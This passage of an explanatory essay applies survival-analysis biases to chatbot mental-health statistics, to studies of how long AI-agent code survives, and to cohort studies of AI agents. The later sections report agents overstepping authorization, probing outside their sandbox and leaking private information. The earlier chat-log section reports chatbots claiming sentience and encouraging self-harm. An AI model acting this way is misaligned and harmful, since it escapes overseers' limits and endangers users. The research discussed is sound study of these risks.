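weekly share = new episodes per user per week × (mean duration in weeks + 1)

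The table shows three situations that would produce a weekly share of 0.07 percent if the number of users is constant and people show detectable signs in every week that includes any part of their episode.

| Length of each episode | New episodes a year per 10,000 users | New episodes a year among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 319 | 25 million |
| 13 weeks | 26 | 2.1 million |
| 51 weeks | 7 | 560,000 |

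The users whom OpenAI flags in a given week are also a length-biased sample. If half of all new episodes last a day and half last 13 weeks, the long ones make up 92 percent of those flagged in any one week. A longer window reduces this bias, and over a full year the long episodes would make up 55 percent.

A falling share would also be hard to interpret. If better responses from ChatGPT shortened every episode from 13 weeks to 6, the share would halve to 0.035 percent. That would be a real benefit, but it wouldn't mean that any episodes had been prevented. The share would also fall if people in crisis stopped using ChatGPT sooner because they had gone into hospital or died.

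OpenAI notes that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector flags 7 users in 10,000 and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of healthy users, about 5 of those 7 are false alarms. OpenAI also says that later measurements may not be comparable with these, because its definitions and tools keep changing.

OpenAI could separate incidence from duration by following the same accounts over time. It would need to report how many of the users flagged in a week had shown no signs in the previous few months, and how many weeks the signs then continued. Accounts that became inactive after a flag would need a separate category, since their users may have recovered or come to serious harm.

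### Chat logs from people who came to harm

Weekly shares don't record what happens during an episode. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides that detail, using logs from 19 people who, by their own or their family's account, were psychologically harmed by their chatbot use. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Many participants came through a support group, and journalists referred others.

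An AI model labeled every message, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78 percent of the time in a test sample. It marked 15.5 percent of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2 percent of the chatbots' messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient. The researchers checked by hand every message it had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4 percent of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9 percent.

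Such a sample is good evidence that these things happen, and it shows in detail how. It can't show how often they happen among chatbot users in general, and Moore and colleagues say it isn't representative. They excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the selection explains why delusions appear in all 19. The sample also lacks a comparison group of unharmed users, whose chatbots may have flattered them just as much.

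The survey ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and people could volunteer only once they had recognized the harm. Someone still convinced by a delusion in January would have had no reason to take part, so the sample probably lacks the longest episodes. This is a form of right truncation, and it would bias the sample in the opposite direction from a weekly count, which is more likely to include long episodes than short ones. People who died are also missing unless someone else could provide their logs, as happened in one case.

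Length bias also affects the analysis of the logs, because most of it uses the message as the unit. The median conversation has 14 messages, but the mean is 82, so a few conversations must be extremely long. The standard deviation is at least the gap between the mean and the median, which is 68 here. By the length-bias formula, a randomly chosen message therefore comes from a conversation that averages at least 82 + 68²/82, or about 138 messages. Percentages of messages mostly describe these extremely long conversations and the people who had them.

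This complicates one of the study's most striking findings, that conversations continue for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The comparison adjusts for a message's relative position in the conversation. If that means the fraction of the conversation already completed, then messages at the same position have different amounts of conversation left only because their conversations differ in total length. The result would then show that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, which could be because romance keeps people talking or because people express romantic interest only after talking for a long time. Moore and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. It would come closer to separating them to count messages from the start of each conversation and compare conversations that had reached the same length with and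 without a romantic message.

Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports on a review of records at a large medical center, where 61 percent of the cases linked to chatbots involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. That would suggest first-episode patients are more vulnerable only if they make up a smaller share of all the center's psychosis patients. A list of everyone under treatment on a given day would be a poor basis for that comparison, because it would consist largely of people who had been ill for years.

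## How long code written by AI agents lasts

Anyone can follow the code in an open-source project over time, whereas only the company behind a chatbot can follow its users. The project's *repository*, its public store of code, records the date of every change to every line. AI agents now contribute to many such projects by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes that the maintainers can merge or reject. Several research groups have used repository records to study whether merged code gets changed sooner if an agent wrote it than if a person did.

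Most of this work tracks each line of code from its merge (time zero) until it is first changed or deleted (the event). This event is an unreliable sign of harm. Developers also rewrite lines to add features, rename variables or tidy the layout, and a faulty line may stay untouched because nobody has noticed the fault. Bug fixes are a closer but still rough proxy for harm.

### Answers that conflict

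Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and compared agents' lines with human lines in the same repository. They found no clear difference in the overall rate of change (hazard ratio 1.11, 95 percent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). Agents' lines had a higher rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes (hazard ratio 1.49, 1.05 to 2.12). By 180 days after the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agents' lines and 2.7 percent of human lines. The ratio for corrective changes was almost the same, 1.46, in a model that treated rewrites for other reasons as competing events.

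A simple count from the same data gives the opposite result, but it doesn't adjust for the age of the lines or how busy each project was. About 76 percent of agents' lines survived to the end of the study, compared with 66 percent of human lines. Agents' lines were newer on average, so there had been less time to change them.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that fixed a merged one within 30 days. They used a language model, checked against human annotators, to determine whether each candidate fixed the earlier change. They found fixes for 3.68 percent of agents' merged pull requests and 2.34 percent of humans'. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans' (1.10 to 2.39).

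Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, found the opposite for whole files. They compared 508 agent-created files with 508 human-created files from the same 100 repositories. Bug fixes made up 11.7 percent of later commits (saved sets of changes) to the agent files and 16.8 percent of those to the human files. Agent files averaged 0.36 bug fixes each, and human files 0.56. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the agents' code was better, since developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, and some files may see little use.

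Results also vary by agent. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found that maintainers reverted, or undid, 6.1 percent of merged changes by OpenAI's Codex within 90 days, compared with 14.5 percent for Cognition's Devin and 11.5 percent for people. The five agents in the study look safer than people when pooled, at 7.7 percent, but only because Codex wrote about three-quarters of their merged pull requests. The studies also disagree on which agent is worse. In data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Codex's code needed verified fixes more often than Devin's, at 5.5 percent against 3.7 percent.

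### The same code in 88 analyses

These studies differ in data and methods, so it is hard to tell which explains the conflict. For *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) assembled one set of code that could help to separate the two. It consists of 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories, 1,470 from agents and 1,332 from people, which together added 854,139 lines. All were merged before August 2025, and the researchers followed them to the end of that year, so every line had at least five months of follow-up. They analyzed Devin, to which developers hand over whole tasks, separately from GitHub Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which people supervise more closely.

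In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same three researchers analyzed this code in 88 ways, 44 for Devin and 44 for the supervised agents. They varied how a program traces a line through later versions, which files count, what counts as a change, and whether the unit is a line, a block of consecutive lines or a pull request. They also compared agents' code with human code from either all the repositories or only the same repository.

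A program that tracks a line of code by its line number records a change whenever someone inserts text above that line. In a manual check, only 36 percent of the changes that such a program reported were real, compared with 99 percent for a program that matched the line itself.

Others are harder to settle, and the largest effect came from how the researchers calculated uncertainty. Lines in one repository tend to change together. In one project, for example, a single commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. Such lines carry less information than the same number of independent ones, as do several incidents from one faulty agent. *Clustering* the errors by repository accounts for this by, in effect, treating each repository as the independent unit. For Devin's lines, this widened the confidence interval from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89.

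The table shows how many analyses found that agents' code lasted clearly longer than human code, showed no clear difference, or changed clearly sooner.

| Code, and the human code compared with it | Lines treated as independent: longer / no difference / sooner | Errors clustered by repository: longer / no difference / sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, all repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
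| Supervised agents, same repository | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin, all repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, same repository | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

Rahman and colleagues shuffled the labels "agent" and "human" among the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses to see how many clear verdicts chance alone would produce. About a third of the shuffles produced at least three "sooner" verdicts for Devin across all repositories, so the three in the real data are weak evidence. Fewer than 1 in 100 produced as many as 13 "longer" verdicts for the supervised agents.

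### One pull request with 36,537 lines

The unit matters because pull requests differ greatly in size. One that Devin opened in a project called pdfme added 36,537 lines, or 41.7 percent of all Devin's lines in the data. Only 4.8 percent of the lines in that pull request had changed by the end of the study. Overall, 21.5 percent of Devin's lines had changed, compared with 25.0 percent of human lines. Without the pdfme pull request, Devin's figure would be about 33 percent.

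The next table compares Devin's code with human code from all repositories, with errors clustered by repository.

| How Devin's code enters the analysis | Hazard ratio | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Lines, without the pdfme pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
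| Lines, only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |
| The same pull requests, followed for only five months | 1.72 | 1.01 to 2.92 |

Blocks give the highest ratio of the three units partly because Devin made many small changes, which have little effect when every line has the same weight. Devin's blocks also had ratios above 1 when the researchers compared them only with human blocks of similar size. Block size therefore doesn't explain the result, even though longer blocks are more likely to count as changed because a change to any one line is enough.

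This resembles length bias, except that large units dominate here instead of long-lasting ones. Suppose pull request i adds nᵢ lines and a share pᵢ of them later changes. The share of all lines that change is then

Σ nᵢpᵢ / Σ nᵢ = p̄ + Cov(n, p) / n̄

where p̄ is the average share per pull request, n̄ is the average size, and Cov(n, p) is the covariance between size and share. In the length-bias formula, duration is both the weight and the thing measured, so the covariance becomes a variance and the error always goes upward. Here it can go either way, and for Devin it is negative because the largest pull requests changed least. In the first study, Rahman and colleagues found that an average of 38.0 percent of the lines in each Devin pull request changed, but only 23.6 percent of all Devin's lines. For human code the figures were 34.5 and 30.1 percent. Devin's code therefore changed more often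 than human code by one count and less often by the other.

These data need no correction for missing cases, unlike an auditor's list of running deployments, because they already include the small pull requests. A team estimating how many lines it will have to rewrite should count lines, and a maintainer predicting what will happen to the next pull request should count pull requests.

Human code has outliers too. Projects often store third-party code or automatically generated files in their repositories and replace them in bulk. The data contain about 205,000 such lines, 96 percent of them from human pull requests and most of those from a single file. If these lines are kept, the share of changed human lines rises from 25.0 to 46.5 percent, and Devin's line-level ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.39 even though Devin's own code is the same.

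Dividing by size can mislead in a similar way, by making larger pull requests look more stable. Kraishan measures *churn* as the number of later commits to a pull request's most-changed file for every 100 lines the pull request changed. Median churn was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but the median pull request changed 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. Multiplying the medians suggests about 2.5 later commits for a typical Claude Code pull request and 2.8 for a typical human one, so most of the tenfold gap in churn comes from size. Comparisons with other agents may have the same problem to a lesser degree, since *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that the median AI-assisted commit adds 31 lines and the median human one 11.

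### Eight months of follow-up

Five months is short for code that may stay in use for years, so a researcher might reasonably keep only the pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up. This raises Devin's line-level ratio from 0.90 to 1.70, but the increase does not mean that Devin's code holds up at first and deteriorates later.

Because the study ended on December 31, 2025, only code merged by about the end of April could have eight months of follow-up. Requiring that much follow-up removed 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests, including the one in pdfme, and 61.7 percent of Devin's lines. Rahman and colleagues checked what caused the shift by keeping the 270 older pull requests but ignoring everything more than 150 days after each merge. The ratio was 1.72, so the extra months of observation made almost no difference. Removing only the pdfme pull request from the full data gave a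 ratio of 1.42, which accounts for most of the shift.

The requirement doesn't create immortal time, because it depends on the merge date, which is known at time zero. A rule that kept only lines still unchanged after eight months would create it. But the requirement does limit the result to Devin's pull requests from early 2025, and Devin's later work may have been different. When Rahman and colleagues looked only at pull requests merged from May 16 onward, comparing code within repositories and giving each pull request equal weight, Devin's ratio was 0.61 (0.44 to 0.84). Only 133 Devin pull requests remained, and the method differs from the one that produced the 1.70, so the gap between the two ratios exaggerates any change over time.

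When the use of agents is growing quickly, requiring even a short follow-up period can exclude much of their code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues kept only merges with a full 30 days of follow-up, which excluded a third of the agents' 6,774 merged pull requests and more than half of Claude Code's. In their comparison with human code, the 30-day risk of a fix among the remaining merges was 3.68 percent for agents and 2.34 percent for people. Their Kaplan-Meier curves, which also include the newest merges, put the risk at 4.5 and 2.6 percent. Agents' newest merges may therefore have needed fixes more often than their older ones.

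### Repositories that vanished

A repository's history includes lines that lasted a day as well as lines that lasted a year, so individual lines are not subject to the delayed entry that hid early miscarriages from pregnancy studies. Left truncation can still occur at the level of the project, because if an owner deletes a repository before researchers collect their data, all of its code is missing.

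None of these studies measures how much code was lost this way before collection began. Most start from AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests up to August 1, 2025. A project that started using an agent in January and disappeared before AIDev's creators collected their data would not appear in it.

The studies do report some losses after that point. Rahman and colleagues couldn't use two repositories because one was no longer public and the other's history had been rewritten, but these contained similar numbers of merged pull requests from agents (36) and people (35). Kraishan found that 991 of 30,721 pull requests (3.2 percent) had since been deleted or legally blocked, either individually or along with their repositories.

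That overall figure seems to hide large differences between agents. Devin had 2,595 merged pull requests in Kraishan's data, but the analysis of reverts includes only 2,185 of them, so 16 percent are missing, compared with about 1 percent for people. Devin's revert rate in the analysis is 14.5 percent, but its true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 28 percent, depending on how many of the missing pull requests were reverted. The human rate could only be between 11 and 13 percent, so Devin's is probably still higher.

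Filters can also remove struggling projects. Rahman and colleagues cut their sample from 816 repositories to 215, partly by excluding the least active ones and those whose owners had archived them (closed them to further changes). Xia and Miller required at least three months with agents' pull requests and at least ten commits a month over the previous six months. These requirements, along with minimum numbers of pull requests, excluded 2,631 of 2,831 projects. A project that stopped using an agent after one month because of poor results would be excluded.

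Comparing code within repositories limits the bias from projects that disappear, because their human code and their agents' code both drop out of the data. The hazard ratio is still valid for the remaining projects, but it would understate the overall problem if agents' code did especially badly, relative to human code, in the projects that disappeared. This is plausible, since Xia and Miller found that a project's hazard ratio for agents' code was about 6 percent higher for every additional 10 percentage points of its pull requests that were merged without review, and careless projects may also be more likely to fail.

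### Results that depend on the method and results that don't

The most consistent finding is that code from supervised agents lasts at least as long as human code. Rahman and colleagues found a ratio below 1 in 42 of the 44 analyses. Most of the evidence comes from Copilot, whose lines had a ratio of 0.65 (0.46 to 0.95) relative to human lines in the same repositories.

But none of the 88 analyses compared code merged in the same month, and the supervised agents' pull requests were newer. Their median merge date was June 18, compared with April 9 for people's pull requests. When the first study compared code within both repository and month, the ratio for supervised agents was 0.96 (0.74 to 1.24). That estimate is imprecise because only 128 of the 657 repository-month combinations contained both kinds of code, but much of the advantage may still come from when the code was merged.

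People made most of the later changes to agents' code, whichever unit and period the researchers used. Agents' share was largest, at 30 percent, among pull requests that changed Devin's code within a week. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code also made 70 percent of the verified fixes, but fixes are a small part of all later changes.

The data don't show whether Devin's code changes at a higher or lower rate than human code. Only 31 repositories contain both, and a comparison within them could reliably detect a difference only if one kind of code changed at more than three times the rate of the other.

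The result for bug fixes, the changes most closely related to harm, depends on how researchers identify them. The commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines had a message beginning with "fix", so a keyword rule counted it as a bug fix, while two of three language models classified it as an improvement. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with language-model labels, and neither was clearly different from 1. Xia and Miller's own classifier, which combined rules with a language model, agreed with human labels much better than those keyword rules did, though they checked it on only 100 commits. Their ratio of 1.49 is therefore better evidence than the 0.68, but its interval starts at 1.05, so it needs confirmation in other repositories.

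## Two hundred AI agents followed from their first task

The studies of AI-written code relied on records that projects kept for other reasons. Researchers can prevent many timing errors by first choosing whom to follow and then recording what happens to them, a design called a *prospective cohort*. The well-known Nurses' Health Study, for example, enrolled American nurses in 1976. One analysis followed 118,539 of these nurses for eight years, all free of heart disease, stroke and cancer at the start, to see whether smokers had more strokes.

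In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) applied the same design to AI agents. They enrolled 200 agents built on nine language models and gave each agent the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order. The agents could run code and shell commands, and software logged every command. Each agent also kept a notebook that carried over from task to task.

Each task came with a folder of files. The researchers told the agents which files the task needed and that the others were not part of it, but did not ask them to open the others or forbid it. The exposure, *curiosity*, was opening any of those other files. The outcome, *probing*, was acting outside the assignment, for example by listing files elsewhere on the machine, searching the system or trying something the sandbox blocked. Opening a file inside the task folder never counted as probing.

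### One command at a time

An agent enters the cohort at its first task, with an empty history. Its age is the number of tasks it has completed. Jiang and Colditz measured age in tasks rather than hours because models work at different speeds, so after one hour a fast agent might be on its last task and a slow one on its sixth.

Time within a task is measured in commands. Each task starts a new period of risk, which ends at the first probe or at the end of the task, so an agent that probes in task 3 is at risk again in task 4. An agent counts as curious only after it opens an unneeded file. The invented log below illustrates one task.

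| Command | What the agent does | Status in the cohort | Status under "curious at any point in this task" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the instructions | Not curious | Curious |
| 2 | Opens a file the task needs | Not curious | Curious |
| 3 | Looks for missing values | Not curious | Curious |
| 4 | Opens a file the task doesn't need | Becomes curious | Curious |
| 5 | Fits a statistical model | Curious | Curious |
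| 6 | Lists the files in another folder | Curious; first probe, so risk ends | Curious |

Under the rule in the last column, the time before the agent opens the unneeded file is immortal. If the agent had probed at command 2, its period of risk would have ended there, and the task would have counted as not curious.

Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks of ten commands each, and every command has a 2 percent chance of being a probe, whether or not the agent has been curious. In half of the tasks with no probe in the first four commands, the agent shows curiosity by opening an unneeded file at command 4. If whole tasks are grouped by whether the agent was curious at any point, 53 of the 461 curious tasks (11 percent) and 130 of the other 539 (24 percent) contain a probe, an odds ratio of 0.40. Curiosity would seem to prevent probing, much as the useless tool seemed to prevent harm. Even if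 curiosity doubled the chance of a probe at every later command, the odds ratio would still be below 1, at 0.87.

This assumes that the analyst stops reading each log at the first probe. An analyst who reads to the end of the task would also count curiosity that came after a probe. If agents that have already left the folder tend to look through its spare files later, the analyst would wrongly attribute probes to curiosity that came after them.

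Jiang and Colditz avoid both mistakes by updating each agent's status as the task goes on. Tankpinou Zoumenou and colleagues argue that follow-up time must be split into short intervals when an exposure develops during follow-up, and here each interval is a single command, which is about as short as possible. The analysis also adjusts for the model, the task and the command number, so it roughly compares agents on the same model at the same point in the same task. Agents that were curious only in earlier tasks form a separate category, like former smokers in a study that compares current smokers with people who never smoked.

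Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used a similar model for 84,540 agent runs of up to 20 steps. At each step an agent could take a small reward and stop, or wait for a larger one. If hₜ is the chance that an agent still waiting at step t gives in, the model is

log(hₜ / (1 − hₜ)) = αₜ + βx

where αₜ lets the chance differ from step to step and x describes the conditions of the run. The researchers set those conditions before the first step, for example by telling an agent to act as a child or an adult. No agent had to last long enough to join a group, so immortal time could not arise. Jiang and Colditz didn't assign curiosity because an agent that is curious on instruction may only be obeying.

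Measuring time in tasks is imperfect, because an agent that does very little in a task has few chances to probe. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that each offered a tempting but unauthorized shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped its authorization in 57 percent of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in 3 percent, but Maverick completed only 27 percent of its tasks. Comparing agents at the same command number, as Jiang and Colditz do, reduces this problem.

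### Curiosity faded and probing did not

The agents finished all 3,600 planned tasks. They were curious in 834 (23 percent) and probed in 641 (18 percent). The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high for agents that had been curious earlier in the task as for agents that had never been curious (95 percent confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55).

If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid an estimated 25 percent (5 to 38 percent) of probing events. Jiang and Colditz suggest limiting which files an agent can open. That might prevent less than 25 percent of probing events, because their definition of probing includes trying to open a blocked file.

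Curiosity fell from 32 percent of the agents' first six tasks to 19 percent of the other twelve. Probing stayed between 17 and 19 percent throughout, and Jiang and Colditz conclude that waiting for curiosity to fade would not remove the risk. But the steady rate doesn't show that curiosity is harmless. If curiosity causes a quarter of all probing, its decline should have lowered the probing rate by only 2 or 3 percentage points, and the cohort is too small to rule out a fall of that size.

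A bigger problem is that every agent did the tasks in the same order. Curiosity may have declined because the agents changed, or because the later folders held less interesting files. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a trend can mislead. An email agent worked through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, dating from the period when the company was nearing collapse. Violations such as leaking private information increased over time, but they also increased for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved the agent's memory at different stages and tested each version on the same questions. Jiang and Colditz could separate the effect of experience from that of task content by shuffling the order of the tasks, or by starting some fresh agents at task 10.

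The second cohort followed 106 agents on the same nine models through 20 tasks. The exposure was how often, in previous tasks, an agent had checked its data before deciding how to analyze them. The outcome was a wrong or missing answer in the next task, so the exposure always came first. Agents got 30 percent of tasks wrong, and the odds of a wrong answer were 18 percent lower for each standard deviation of extra checking (odds ratio 0.82, 0.67 to 0.98). If the link is causal, about 7 percent of wrong answers (0 to 14) would have been avoided had every agent checked as often as the top quarter did. Agents checked their data in 83 percent of the first ten tasks and 68 percent of the last ten, but the fixed task order makes that decline hard to interpret too.

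### All the probing came from 72 agents

Left truncation can't affect these cohorts, because every agent was new when logging began and no earlier failure could have removed any. Length bias can't favor long-lasting agents either, because the researchers chose the agents before they started work and all of them finished the full list. A related problem may remain if the analysis weights every command equally, since agents that issue many commands would count for more, as Devin's largest pull request did.

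Differences between agents are a more serious concern. All 641 tasks with probing came from 72 agents, which probed in about half of their tasks on average. If every agent had the same 18 percent chance of probing in each task, about six of the 200 would have finished without probing, but 128 did.

Some of this must reflect differences between models, which the analysis adjusts for. But agents on the same model can also diverge. One might write in its notebook during the first task that useful files lie outside the folder, and reread the note before every later task. In the second cohort, when two agents on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19 percent of pairs. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran agents through simulated weeks of real news and market data. On all eight tasks, differences between repeat runs of the same model and setup were the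 largest source of variation in scores. In some runs an agent kept repeating the same mistake, such as sleeping too long between actions.

Lasting differences of this kind could produce the whole association. Suppose a model has two kinds of agents, each kind carries out 50 tasks, and curiosity has no effect on probing in either kind. Roaming agents are curious in 30 of their tasks and probe in 40 percent. The others are curious in 10 and probe in 10 percent. Agents then probe in 13 of the 40 tasks where they were curious and 12 of the 60 where they were not, an odds ratio of 1.93.

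Comparing curious agents with agents that have never been curious makes this bias more likely, because the two groups are mostly different agents. Comparing each agent's curious tasks with its own other tasks would remove any difference between agents that lasts through all 18 tasks.

An agent's state can also change within a task. Michael Iannelli and Alan Ai (2026), in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, studied a similar problem in people's web browsing. People search Google more than usual after a chatbot answers them, but they often consult the chatbot during busy stretches of browsing. Iannelli and Ai identified moments when the same people had been browsing just as actively but had received no chatbot answer. Searches increased after these moments too, by 76 percent as much as after chatbot answers (64 to 88 percent).

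An agent that is already searching through files may likewise open an unneeded one and then leave the folder, without the first act causing the second. Jiang and Colditz's logs would allow a version of Iannelli and Ai's test, using moments when an agent had been listing files just as actively but had not opened an unneeded one. An experiment that left the unneeded files out of a random half of the task folders would be more convincing. It would show how much probing results from curiosity, without telling any agent how to behave.

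### Longer working lives

The paper came out in November 2026, and no one seems to have published a reply yet. Jiang and Colditz say their results show what the design can estimate, not how deployed agents behave. How often an agent is curious must depend partly on how many spare files the researchers put in the folder. Most of the probing they recorded would do no damage by itself, so the cohort measures a possible warning sign of harm.

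Eighteen tasks are also too few to reveal harm that develops slowly, such as the rise in violations that Al-Tawaha and colleagues found in office assistants. They tested the assistants at every 200th interaction, over streams of about 4,000, and counted violations that came from the agent's memory, such as giving one patient's details to another. The rate on a fixed set of questions rose to between 30 and 50 percent with memory designs that search widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10 and 20 percent with a design that favors recent messages. These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers picked questions that had already caused violations in a pilot.

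Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, followed agents for 50 to 200 sessions. By session 50, agents that managed their own notes, somewhat like those in Jiang and Colditz's cohorts, had lost 76 percent of the tested facts when they ran on GPT-4o mini and 9 percent when they ran on GPT-6 Luna. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the model behind some agents' memory at session 30. In the worst case, the agent lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than a matching agent whose model stayed the same. Jiang and Colditz compare an agent's model to a person's genes, which are fixed at entry. But the model could change during a long study of deployed agents, and the analysis would then have to treat it as a time-varying exposure.

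Longer studies also bring back the problem of agents leaving early. In Jin and colleagues' simulation, a run ends when the agent has used up its budget, so the most active agents may leave first.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated societies of ten agents each for 15 days and counted thefts, assaults and arson. All the agents in the society running on Grok 4.1 Fast died within four days, so its total stopped growing. It had 4.6 violations per 100 actions, close to the 5.3 in the society running on Gemini 3 Flash, where all ten agents survived and the total kept climbing. In a fifth society, which mixed four models, the total rose quickly and then leveled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behavior had reached a ceiling or that the agents had begun to restrain one another. But only three of those ten agents survived to the end, so the total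 could have leveled off because fewer agents were left to commit violations. Dividing each day's violations by that day's actions would help distinguish these explanations.
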